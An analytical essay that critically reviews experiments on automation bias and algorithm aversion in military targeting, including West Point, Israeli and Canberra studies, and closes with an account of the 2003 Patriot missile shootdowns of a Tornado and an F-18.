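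Whether the advice came from a human or a machine had little effect on switching. Participants switched most often for the human analyst when advisers were described as well tested, but more often for the algorithm when advisers were still in training. Horowitz and Kahn infer that people expect different levels of performance from humans and machines. But in their regressions, the "extensive testing" description raised switching by 1.7 percentage points for the algorithm and 1.6 points for the analyst. These effects are nearly equal, so the reversal must have been very small. Harder rounds had a larger effect, of about four points.

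The practice scores are a bigger problem for interpreting these results. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, and guessing between the two possible answers would average 2.5. Someone who barely beats chance should accept the view of almost any adviser with relevant training. Following the advice was therefore often reasonable, even though the researchers had made it worthless.

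### How knowledge of AI affected switching

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to find out whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently. They expected complete beginners to distrust it, people with a little knowledge to trust it too much, and well-informed people to fall in between. This prediction follows the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge produces more confidence than it justifies.

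The researchers measured each participant's background in AI with an index from 0 to 1, combining quiz questions, exposure to the subject and practical experience. For rounds with AI advice, the predicted probability of switching rose and then fell with background, as expected. Their model put it at 20% for people with no background, 25% at its peak and 16% at the top of the scale.

The rise is better supported than the fall. The published coefficients give the 16% figure only for a perfect index score of 1, and nobody scored above about 0.9. At that score, the coefficients predict 18% to 19%, only slightly less than for people with no background. More than three quarters of the participants scored below the model's peak, which is at an index of about 0.42. The simple averages also decline among people with more background, so the fall isn't purely a product of the formula, but it depends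 on relatively few people. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants fully answered both quiz questions.

These figures also count every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they measure only how much people relied on the algorithm. Someone who corrected a mistake with its help counts the same as someone who gave up a correct answer because of it. Calling the middle of the curve "automation bias" would require evidence that people there relied on the algorithm more than they should have.

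### The same task at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying the public partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested that assumption by giving the task to West Point cadets in May 2025. They invited 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

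The researchers tested three hypotheses. Cadets might show more automation bias than the public, because armies value speed and officers may not understand AI's technical limits. They might instead show less, because of their military education and familiarity with the technology. The researchers expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion in either case.

The researchers measured errors using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the recommendation. They counted switching from a correct answer to a wrong one as automation bias, and failing to follow correct advice as algorithm aversion.

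| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Answers changed, all rounds with advice | 23% | 14% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice, coded as automation bias | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Predicted automation bias when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice, coded as algorithm aversion | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The two sets of automation bias figures differ because they are percentages of different totals. The lower figures appear to include rounds in which the AI was right, where this error was impossible. When the AI was wrong, it misled the public in roughly one round in five and the cadets in one in twelve. The cadets' advantage may be even larger, since they were probably right more often initially and so had more correct answers to abandon. But the result depends on only 20 cadet errors, and the model's 95% confidence interval for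 the cadets runs from 4.4% to 12.1%.

The switching rates are less clear because the article's text gives 11.6% for the public and 6.5% for the cadets, about half the figures in its tables, without explaining the difference. The figures in the text may include only switches to a wrong answer. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their minds much less often than the public.

By the measure used in the text, cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training. The public's rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Cadets treated human and machine advice about the same.

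Kahn and colleagues take this as evidence that cadets are better calibrated, meaning that their trust more closely matches the system's reliability. Paying attention to whether a system has been tested is a good habit, but "extensive testing" doesn't mean that the system did well in the tests, and here the well-tested advisers were wrong as often as the others. When half the advice is wrong, people who are good at the task do well by keeping their first answer, and cadets who kept theirs might have done worse with a good algorithm. An experiment in which one adviser was right 90% of the time and another 60% could show whether cadets adjust to actual reliability.

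### Why the algorithm aversion result says little

Cadets showed algorithm aversion at almost the same rate as the public, so the third hypothesis failed. Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. Both findings are hard to interpret because of how the researchers seem to have counted aversion.

The cadets' results cover 516 rounds, and the AI should have been right in about 258 of them. The researchers coded 229 of those (89%) as algorithm aversion. If they counted only rounds in which a cadet disagreed with the correct advice and kept their own answer, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 229 of the 258 rounds, which is implausible for people who got 77% right in practice. The count must include many rounds in which the cadet already had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

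Under this coding, a cadet who identified every aircraft correctly and never changed an answer would score about 50% for algorithm aversion and zero for automation bias. The actual cadets scored 44.4% and 3.9%. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. A better measure would be how often participants kept their first answer when it was wrong and the AI was right.

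The experiment shows fairly clearly that wrong advice misled cadets less often, but it doesn't show whether they used correct advice well. It also doesn't cover errors of omission.

### Does training explain the difference?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits the cadets' results to West Point's efforts to teach them about AI. The academy's theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". Horowitz told Defense One that the study suggests training to reduce automation bias "could be effective". In the study itself, however, the researchers say they can't prove that training was the cause.

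The cadets weren't randomly assigned to training or tested before and after it. They differed from the public sample in many other ways. For example, 59% of the cadets had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36% of the public, and 72% were men, compared with 43%. West Point also selects its students, and more than half of the cadets invited to take the survey didn't complete it. Careful or technically minded people may have been more likely both to take part and to check the aircraft properly.

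The groups also differ in nationality, since the cadets attend an American academy and the comparison group came from nine countries. The statistical model for automation bias doesn't adjust for country, although the earlier study did. Comparing the cadets only with American students would be fairer, but if the 702 people in the comparison group were evenly spread across the nine countries, only about 78 would be American.

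The public also answered in 2022, while the cadets answered in 2025, after chatbots had become widely available. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of AI and that the average person probably hadn't learned much more about the technology in between. They accept, though, that some of the cadets' higher AI scores reflect three more years of exposure to AI tools.

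Effort could also matter. Cadets received a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points for completing the survey. This gave them no direct reason to be accurate, but they may have taken an invitation from their own course director more seriously than the public took a polling company's questionnaire. The public's practice scores were close to what guessing would produce, which suggests that some people may not have tried very hard.

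Careless answers can look like automation bias. Someone who clicks at random without reading the advice will start with the right answer half the time and switch to the wrong one in half of those cases, so they will appear to make an automation bias error in 25% of rounds with wrong advice. Suppose that a quarter of the public clicked at random and the rest behaved exactly like cadets. The public would then switch in 23% of rounds, as it did, and its error rate would be 12.5%. This would account for about two fifths of the gap between the public's actual error rate of 18.2% and the cadets' 8.3%. The example shows how much carelessness could contribute, but there is no direct evidence that so many people clicked at random.

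The researchers' own model helps somewhat in choosing between explanations because it adjusts for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. After this adjustment, cadets still have only about 0.39 times the odds of following wrong advice, with a wide confidence interval of about 0.19 to 0.81. Five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so some of the remaining difference may come from cadets being better at recognising aircraft.

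AI background had no detectable effect in this model, though one would expect better-informed participants to make fewer of these errors if learning about AI had protected the cadets. Military training might have worked in some other way, such as by teaching cadets to check a target against a reference card before deciding. Kahn and colleagues also mention that cadets expect to depend on such systems in combat, which would give them a reason to be careful even without a course on AI.

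West Point could test the training claim fairly easily by randomly choosing half of the classes on the compulsory course to have a lesson on automation bias before the survey and giving the others the same lesson afterwards. A second test some months later would show whether any effect lasts. The sample should also include sergeants and experienced officers, since Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

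Even if training works, it may not be enough. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examine cases involving Tesla's driver assistance, airliners and air defence, and recommend training alongside better design and organisational processes. They note that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. The West Point researchers argue that if an army's standard procedures require operators to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, operators who follow them will repeat the algorithm's mistakes however well they understand AI.

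### A replica of an Israeli targeting system

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky came closer to actual strike decisions than the aircraft task, in which nobody fires a weapon. For *Black Box Warfare*, published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, they built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, as reproduced by the security writer Bruce Schneier, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property).

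Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was greatest when expected collateral damage was high, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

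The soldiers approved fewer of the machine's strikes, but they should have approved more if they automatically regarded machine intelligence as more objective. This finding is important because many legal scholars assume that officers will approve whatever an algorithm proposes. The sample was also much larger than in most military experiments, and the participants were more like the people who will use such systems than students or online volunteers are.

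Comparing approval rates by source can't show whether participants caught mistakes. Suppose officers approve 90% of bad strikes proposed by a human analyst and 80% of equally bad strikes proposed by software. The comparison would indicate algorithm aversion, even though the officers were relying too much on both sources.

Settling this would require including strikes that participants ought to reject, such as one based on an out-of-date address, and reporting approval rates for those strikes separately. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky mentions any planted errors. The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, also frames the question as deference to AI or human intelligence. The reported results therefore support the statement that there was no automation bias only as a claim about which source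 people prefer.

It's also uncertain whether the lower approval for machine proposals was a mistake. Participants may have had reasons to think the software was worse, and some had presumably seen media reports about inaccurate AI targeting in Gaza. An experiment with a replica can't establish whether they were right, because that depends on the accuracy of the real systems.

A small difference in trust could also explain why expected civilian harm mattered so much. Suppose an officer believes that a human analyst's report is right 95% of the time and the software's report 90% of the time. If she considers a mistaken strike three times as bad as a missed target, she should approve whenever she is at least 75% sure the report is right, so either report is good enough. If many civilians live nearby and she considers a mistake ten times as bad, she needs to be about 91% sure, so only the human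 analyst's report is good enough. The difference in trust now affects her decision, even though she trusts the software as much as before.

Fear of blame is another possible explanation. An officer who approves a strike that kills a family can later say that an experienced analyst vouched for the target, but may find it harder to defend having relied on software. If fear of blame explains the preference, officers would favor the human report most strongly when civilian deaths were likely, even if they thought both reports equally accurate. Researchers could test this by asking participants how accurate they thought each report was and how much blame they would expect if the strike went wrong.

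Approval also depends on how willing a person is to use force. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) notes that vengefulness towards the adversary, being male and conservative politics were associated with approving more strikes. Random assignment should prevent these differences from distorting the comparison between human and machine sources. But an overall approval rate can't be read as a measure of trust in the intelligence, because an officer who wants revenge may approve a strike even if she doubts the evidence.

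A lower approval rate wouldn't necessarily mean fewer strikes either, because an AI system could propose far more targets. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that identifies a hundred legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates fifty in a day. If officers approved 80% of the human process's targets and 60% of the system's, to use invented rates, they would approve 80 strikes a year from the human process and almost 11,000 from the system.

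### Whether explanations improved judgement

The replica experiments also tested "explainable AI", features that show users why the software made a recommendation. According to the abstract that Schneier reproduces, these features reduced algorithm aversion and led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information "eliminated" the gap between human and machine sources, but this may mean only that the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

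According to the reader's comment on Schneier's post, the extra information was three pieces of source data for each strike, shown in the second experiment. If everyone in that experiment saw them and nobody in the first did, the estimated effect of the explanations comes from comparing two separate experiments, and other differences between the participants or scenarios could have contributed to it. Showing the explanations to a random half of the participants in the same experiment would avoid this problem.

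The gap could have closed because participants approved more of the machine's proposals, fewer of the human analysts', or both. A rise in approval of the machine's proposals could be good or bad. The table below shows invented results for 100 proposed strikes, of which 80 are sound and 20 should be rejected.

| Illustrative result | Sound strikes approved | Bad strikes approved | All approvals | Share of approvals that are sound |
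|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 6 | 62 | 90% |
| Explanation improves judgement | 68 | 3 | 71 | 96% |
| Explanation mainly persuades | 61 | 10 | 71 | 86% |

Total approvals rise from 62 to 71 with either kind of explanation. In the better case, officers approve more good strikes and reject half of the bad ones they would have approved before. In the worse case, they approve four more bad strikes. Total approvals alone wouldn't show this difference, so an army that adopted the system because its officers trusted it more might end up approving more bad strikes.

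The drone and defence simulations that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed give some reason to expect an improvement. In those simulations, more information about the software's reasoning sometimes helped people reject bad proposals as well as accept good ones. Three pieces of source data would improve an officer's decision if they led the officer to notice that a phone had changed hands or that a photograph was two months old.

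But Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The review found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify a recommendation independently. An explanation can do this if it tells the officer what to check and she has the means to check it.

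The meaning of the smaller gap also depends on whether participants received the additional details for human proposals. If both sources came with the same evidence, participants might have been judging the evidence and paying less attention to who supplied it. This would be an improvement if the evidence was good enough to judge a strike on. If only the machine proposals included the details, some of the extra approval may have been a response to the detail itself.

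Participants' reports of careful thinking wouldn't settle the question. Someone can spend two minutes reading an explanation, feel she has examined it thoroughly and still accept a false conclusion. The abstract's claim of more thoughtful evaluation is therefore compatible with either outcome in the table.

To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers could keep the replica and add errors. Some should be visible in the explanation, such as a source that contradicts the target's supposed location, and some should not. Another commenter on Schneier's post points out that an analyst who can see the system's inputs still can't tell whether it has left something out. If the software shows three reports placing a commander in a house but omits a fourth saying that he left that morning, reading the three more carefully won't reveal the error. The officer would have to ask for other intelligence,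 so the replica would have to allow such requests.

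## What a simulated engagement can and cannot prove

Adding planted errors would fix one weakness in one experiment. How much an army can learn about its own crews from all these studies depends on whether the factor the researchers varied caused the result, whether their measure is closely related to control, whether they observed enough decisions, and whether people would behave the same way in combat. The evidence is strongest on the first of these points and weakest on the last.

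### Cause and effect

Random assignment makes the central comparisons trustworthy. At Merced, the robot disagreed on a fixed schedule while the computer shuffled the pictures, so disagreements didn't fall more often on difficult ones. The robot's verdict is therefore the only plausible reason students changed their answers so much more often when it disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues also registered their predictions in advance and published their data, so other researchers can check the analysis.

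It is less clear why the robot influenced people, but social pressure probably explains little of the effect. The humanoid thanked participants who changed their minds, and it could object, "Wait—you're disengaging when we both agree they are enemies?" Targeting software presumably does neither. But people gave way almost as often to a version that showed its verdicts in a text box and didn't react to their choices.

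Some of the most interesting findings compare groups that were not randomly assigned. The West Point cadets differed from the public in many ways besides their training. The Canberra comparison of clear and blurred video has the same problem. In the blurred-video group, 44% were second-year cadets, compared with none in the clear-video group, and only a third had taken the academy's ethics course, compared with 57%. If the two groups had responded differently to the labels, the blur would have been only one possible reason.

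### Four ways to count over-reliance

The studies also count different things as over-reliance, and for the same person one count can rise while another falls. Suppose an operator judges 200 vehicles in January and 200 in June, after her unit installs a display that shows the software's reasons. For each vehicle, she gives a first answer, sees the software's label and then gives a final answer. In both months, her first answer is right 70% of the time, the software is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They therefore disagree about 76 vehicles each month. She is right about 28 of these and the software about 48.

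In January, she gives way in half of the disagreements, regardless of who is right. In June, she gives way in 8 of the 28 disagreements where she is right and 44 of the 48 where she is wrong. Half of the vehicles are targets and she makes both kinds of error equally often, so she approves 50% of attacks in both months. When a human analyst supplies the labels, she approves 50% in January but 60% in June, because she trusts the analyst more by then.

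| Study | What counts as over-reliance | January | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Reversing an answer after the machine disagrees | 50% | 68% |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Deciding correctly less often with wrong labels than with right ones | 50 points less | 47.5 points less |
| Kahn and colleagues | Switching from a right to a wrong answer when the machine is wrong | 35% | 20% |
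| *Black Box Warfare* | Approving more strikes from software than from a human | No difference | 10 points fewer from software |

She has become more gullible by the Merced measure and more careful by the West Point measure. The Canberra measure barely changes, and the Israeli comparison suggests that she has turned against the software. Her final answers have improved from 75% to 88% correct, but none of the four measures would show this. One study can therefore find automation bias and another algorithm aversion without contradiction, even if the same people took part in both.

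Counting reversals is reasonable when the advice is random, because following it has no benefit on average. With good software, the same method would count the operator's 44 corrections in June as failures. Switches from a right answer to a wrong one are closer to the harm that matters, but researchers can count them only if participants answer before they see the advice. An operator who sees the label along with the picture has no first answer to change. Answering first might also make people more careful, although it didn't protect the participants at Merced.

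All four measures miss what War on the Rocks (2026) calls the "triage trap", in which the software filters out the alternatives and shows the commander only its "best" target. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the commander can't overweight the recommendation, because there is nothing to weigh it against. The article is a commentary and offers no measurements, but an experimenter who shows participants one target at a time builds the same filter into the experiment and can't observe its effects.

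A shot scored as correct also isn't always a justified attack. The Canberra researchers scored every shot at an armed person as correct, although the cadets' instructions allowed them to fire only at people who showed hostile intent. A cadet who held fire because he saw a weapon but no clear threat therefore lost a point, even though he had followed his instructions. This judgement was harder because the role players posing as the cadets' colleagues weren't wearing Australian or allied uniforms.

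These measures are mostly about how people respond to advice. The experiments touch on two conditions for meaningful human control, information and understanding of the system, but they barely test whether a person can intervene. None of the published descriptions mentions a chance to stop an attack after ordering it.

### What 27 cadets could have shown

The Canberra team found no statistically significant effect of labels, but the experiment with blurred video was too small to rule out a large effect. The calculation below uses the published estimates but isn't in the paper.

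In the blurred cabin scene, the coefficient for a correct label is 0.14, with a standard error of 0.30. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues convert coefficients by doubling them, because their coding runs from −1 to 1. The difference between a correct and an incorrect label, in log-odds, would then be 0.28 with a standard error of 0.60, and its 95% confidence interval would be

0.28 ± 1.96 × 0.60 = −0.90 to 1.46

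Converted from logarithms, this is an odds ratio of about 1.3, with an interval from 0.4 to 4.3, meaning that the estimated odds of a correct decision were 1.3 times as high with a correct label as with an incorrect one. If cadets decided correctly half the time with an incorrect label, which is close to their overall rate in this scene, the interval would put their rate with a correct label between 29% and 81%. The data are therefore compatible with correct labels having either a large benefit or a seriously harmful effect.

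The doubling itself is probably a mistake. It works for a variable with two values, such as rifle or camera, but the label has three values and two coefficients. Under standard effects coding, each value contributes as follows:

| Label | First term (0.14) | Second term (−0.55) | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 0.14 |
| None | 0 | 1 | −0.55 |
| Incorrect | −1 | −1 | 0.41 |

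With consistent coding, changing an incorrect label to a correct one changes the log-odds by 0.14 − 0.41 = −0.27, which lowers the chance of a correct decision from 87.3% to about 84%. The researchers instead report an increase to 90.0% because they change the log-odds by +0.28. Their starting figure of 87.3% for an incorrect label is right only if both label terms are −1. When they switch to a correct label, they change the first term but leave the second at −1, a combination that matches none of the three labels.

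The corrected odds ratio is about 0.76, so the best guess is that cadets did slightly worse with correct labels than with incorrect ones. An exact interval requires the covariance between the two coefficients, which the paper doesn't report. If each label appeared equally often, the coefficients would have a correlation of roughly −0.5, giving a standard error of about 0.52 and an interval of about 0.3 to 2.1. If cadets were right 50% of the time with incorrect labels, that interval would put their accuracy with correct labels between 22% and 68%. The new interval is narrower and centred on the other side of no effect, but it still includes effects large enough to matter militarily.

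The researchers would have needed about 350 cadets, each still watching six clips of that scene, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60%. Fewer cadets would have been enough if each had watched more clips.

An experiment can have many participants and still record too few of the decisions that matter. The West Point estimate of automation bias depends on only 20 errors, and the Israeli study's 2,015 participants couldn't make up for its lack of planted errors.

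The scenes in an experiment are a sample too. The large effect of the camera in Canberra comes from one oddly shaped camera, and testing more cadets wouldn't show how people respond to binoculars or a drill. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen asks how representative the scenarios are, and how many are enough, when military AI is tested with its users. He argues against any fixed number and wants more scenarios, and more representative ones, as the risk increases. By that standard, two short scenes are a very small basis for conclusions about opening fire.

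### What would be different in combat

Schraagen repeats a warning that almost any system can look good in a demonstration if the conditions are idealised enough. The warning is about machines, but it also applies to a supervisor tested for twenty minutes in a quiet room. The problem is one of ecological validity, the degree to which behaviour in an experiment matches behaviour in the real setting. Combat differs from the experiments in several ways, and these differences don't all change behaviour in the same direction.

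Stakes are the most obvious difference between simulated and real engagements. Most participants at Merced took the task seriously, but Holbrook and colleagues concede that it wasn't very stressful. Real stakes could make people rely more on software if they defer to a machine partly to share the guilt when things go wrong, which the Canberra team calls moral buffering. Real stakes could also reduce reliance if officers expect more blame for trusting software than for trusting a colleague. Which effect is stronger may depend on whom the army actually punishes.

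Fear for one's own life matters in some of these jobs and not in others. An analyst approving strikes from a headquarters may be as safe as a student in a laboratory, but a ship's crew with a missile closing on them is in danger. None of the four studies comes close to reproducing that situation.

Long, uneventful watches probably make supervision worse. Norman Mackworth (1948) investigated why British radar operators missed submarines by having volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed roughly 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter after that. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Canberra session lasted about 20, including a questionnaire, so both ended before much of this decline would have appeared. Psychologists disagree about how large the decline is outside the laboratory,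 where people can talk, move about and take breaks, and experiments this short can't help settle the question.

If the software is good, its errors would also be rarer in real use than in the laboratory. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport screeners search luggage for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reports that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. That comparison mixes accuracy with predictability, but it is consistent with people missing more errors when errors are rare.

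Operators whose software had been right for three weeks might behave quite differently from the cadets in Canberra, who saw mistakes almost at once. Even at the 80% reliability the Canberra team proposes for future experiments, a cadet with eight labelled clips would see one or two errors within minutes.

All four studies tested people one at a time. In a crew, a second person may notice the bus, or each may assume that the other has checked. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews in a simulated cockpit made about as many automation bias errors as people working alone, so adding a second person isn't a reliable remedy. Nobody in these experiments was under pressure from a superior, either. If a commander asks every hour why the unit has approved so few strikes, an operator needs a better reason to refuse a strike than to approve one.

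Repeated use is the hardest condition to reproduce in a simulation. Operators work with the same software for months and learn from what happens, but what they learn can be wrong. Holbrook and colleagues point out that accuracy can't be measured properly if the military assumes that the people it kills are combatants unless someone proves otherwise. Under that assumption, a civilian killed by mistake would count as a correct strike, and the operator would see the software's record improve. Over time, she may also lose the skill to judge targets without the software. Schraagen describes a related "automation conundrum", in which better automation makes people less able to take over when they need to. A single simulated session can't detect the effects of misleading feedback or the gradual loss of skill.

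### How realistic a simulator has to be

Making the next experiment look more like war would not necessarily improve it. Researchers divide a simulator's fidelity, or resemblance to the real thing, into physical fidelity (the right screens, sounds and controls) and functional fidelity (the right information, choices and consequences). Geoff Norman, Kelly Dore and Lawrence Grierson (2012) reviewed medical training studies that compared elaborate simulators with cheap ones. Trainees learned from both, and the elaborate simulators had little or no advantage. The review concerns learning, not whether a simulator predicts behaviour at work, but it is a reason to work out which features affect the decision before paying for realistic explosions.

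The important features of a simulation for studying supervision are probably clues that could expose a wrong label, enough time for the operator to use them and a reason to do so. A replica of a real targeting console can lack all three, while a plain screen with a video, a map and a way to request another sensor could provide the clues and the time.

Participants' impressions of realism are also a poor guide to how closely a simulation resembles a real engagement. More than half of the Canberra cadets called the scenes completely or mostly realistic, which the researchers take as a sign that their approach served its purpose. But only four of the 81 cadets had combat experience. The others could only compare the clips with their own idea of a checkpoint, which may have come from computer games, since most of them had played shooting games.

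In an article for the Australian Army Research Centre, the same team contrasts its method, which recorded what people did, with earlier research that relied on surveys alone. Recording behaviour is an advantage because the cadets' own accounts of how the labels influenced them didn't match their decisions very well. However, the cadets made those decisions by clicking a mouse, and they knew that no one would be hurt.

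### The case for simple tasks

Simple tasks are useful because they isolate the effect of advice. When the only clue is a symbol that vanishes after 650 milliseconds, the experimenter knows exactly what evidence the participant had, so a change of answer must come from the advice. This is harder to know in realistic scenes, which is why the Canberra team moved from live actors to recorded clips.

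The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in 1983 that many experiments aim to show what can happen, not how often it does. Both of the main findings are useful in this way, but neither gives a rate that an army could put in a safety case. The Merced finding refutes the claim that people will discount a machine that tells them it makes mistakes, and the Canberra finding counts against the claim that people automatically follow whatever appears on the screen.

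Simple tasks can sometimes support a stronger inference. If people miss errors when they are rested, unhurried and free to correct a label at any time, they will presumably miss at least as many when they are tired and have thirty seconds. This reasoning works only where it is clear whether real conditions would make performance better or worse. It works reasonably well for fatigue but badly for higher stakes, because fear of killing the wrong person might make people check more carefully.

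Researchers also have no acceptable way to stage a lethal error, since no ethics committee would let them feed a false target to a crew with a live weapon. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* describes a virtual-reality testbed for emergencies, which Holbrook, Holman and colleagues built because real-world crisis simulations would pose problems. Virtual reality may well frighten participants more than a slideshow does, but they can still end the simulation by taking off the headset.

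### A stronger experiment

A better study is possible with existing methods, though it would be expensive. It would use 60 crews, each with a qualified operator, analyst and commander, and randomly assign 20 crews to each of three conditions: no software, software that needs the crew's consent to attack, and software that attacks unless the crew vetoes it. Each crew would work five four-hour sessions over several weeks and judge about 40 vehicles an hour.

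Most of these studies lack a baseline of crews working without the software. These crews would see the same scenes without labels, and the researchers would separately calculate what the software would have done without a crew. Supervision is worthwhile only if crew and software together do better than either does alone. A consent rule that catches a third of the software's errors is a poor safeguard if crews without the software would have avoided two thirds of them.

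Suppose the software wrongly proposes an attack on 2% of the vehicles. A crew would see a bad proposal roughly every 75 minutes, and the 20 crews in each condition would see 320 in total. That is just about enough to tell crews that miss 20% of the errors from crews that miss 30%. This calculation assumes that every decision is independent, but decisions by the same crew resemble each other, so the real study would need more crews. Even if one group stopped all 320 bad attacks, its true miss rate could still be nearly 1%. Realistic error rates therefore require large studies, which is probably one reason why researchers make half the advice wrong.

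Researchers could film real vehicles that they had placed on a training area, so that they would know the truth about each one. Some of the software's errors should be detectable only if the crew asks for another source. Before the first session, a panel of targeting officers and lawyers would decide which attacks were justified on the information available. Researchers could then score each decision against both the truth and what the crew could have known.

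After a small random sample of approvals, the screen would freeze and the operator would have to justify the attack. In other trials, a bus would drive into the scene after the weapon's release, to test whether the operator could stop it in time. Some of these trials need a harmless change instead, such as a passing cloud, because an operator who aborts every attack would otherwise get a perfect score. One extra session with hardly any proposals would test the operator during a quiet watch, and the commander could receive complaints about slow approvals in a random half of the other sessions.

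The researchers should register all of this in advance, including the main outcome, the rules for excluding people and the smallest effect that would matter. Holbrook and colleagues at Merced registered a target of 100 students but tested 145 when delays in another project gave them the opportunity. Because the plan was public, readers can see the change and judge it. The Canberra team planned a single round, found no effect and then, reasonably, made the clips harder to see. If labels had mattered in the second round, readers would have had to remember that it was the second attempt.

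Even these crews would know that the weapons weren't real. Airports partly solve this problem by inserting fictional images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, so that screeners don't know which bag is a test. On reconnaissance missions, an army could similarly insert false proposals into the live feed of an unarmed drone and record who recommends a strike. With an armed drone, safety would depend on a lock that blocks weapon release on every test target. Crews would soon learn about the lock, and an operator who suspects that a doubtful target is only a test might approve a strike on a real one.

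## What the record of deployed systems shows

Accident inquiries and war reports describe what people did with real weapons, under fear, fatigue and pressure that volunteers in a simulation don't feel. In other respects, they are weaker evidence than experiments. They have no control group that faced the same radar picture without the software, and armies keep many of the logs secret. Investigators mostly study attacks that went wrong, so they rarely record cases where an operator rejected a bad target. Most of the people who describe these events also have an interest in where the blame falls.

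The fullest records come from air defence. Navies and armies have used computers to help run it for over forty years, and there is usually an official inquiry when they shoot down an airliner or an allied aircraft.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement (management by consent), and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it (management by exception). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at much lower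 altitudes, where objects are easier to confuse with one another. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode, but changed its practice in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in each step.

Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the Americans had mistaken it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, and FlightGlobal (2004) relay more of the inquiry's findings, which give this sequence:

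1. Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria covered the many such missiles in use worldwide, not just the threat known from Iraq.
2. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. No answer came, probably because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's equipment without its crew noticing.
3. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.
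4. They launched a missile, which killed both airmen.

So people approved this attack. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules of engagement. FlightGlobal reports that the system was in "autonomous mode", but connects this with the battery's communications equipment. The phrase probably means that the unit lacked its usual links to other units, not that the computer fired by itself.

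The missing reply must have looked like independent confirmation of the label, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either. Wang and colleagues built the same ambiguity into their combat identification experiment.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so, Hawley explains, they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the battle from battalion level gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked onto a US Navy F-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot.

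The commanders had tried to require consent in a system that was set up to fire unless someone vetoed it. The officer thought he would still have a decision to make after his order, but the order released the missile. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not terminating the engagement after launch, a criticism Hawley considers hindsight. The officer could have aborted, but that option was of little use to someone who didn't know, or had forgotten, what his order would do.

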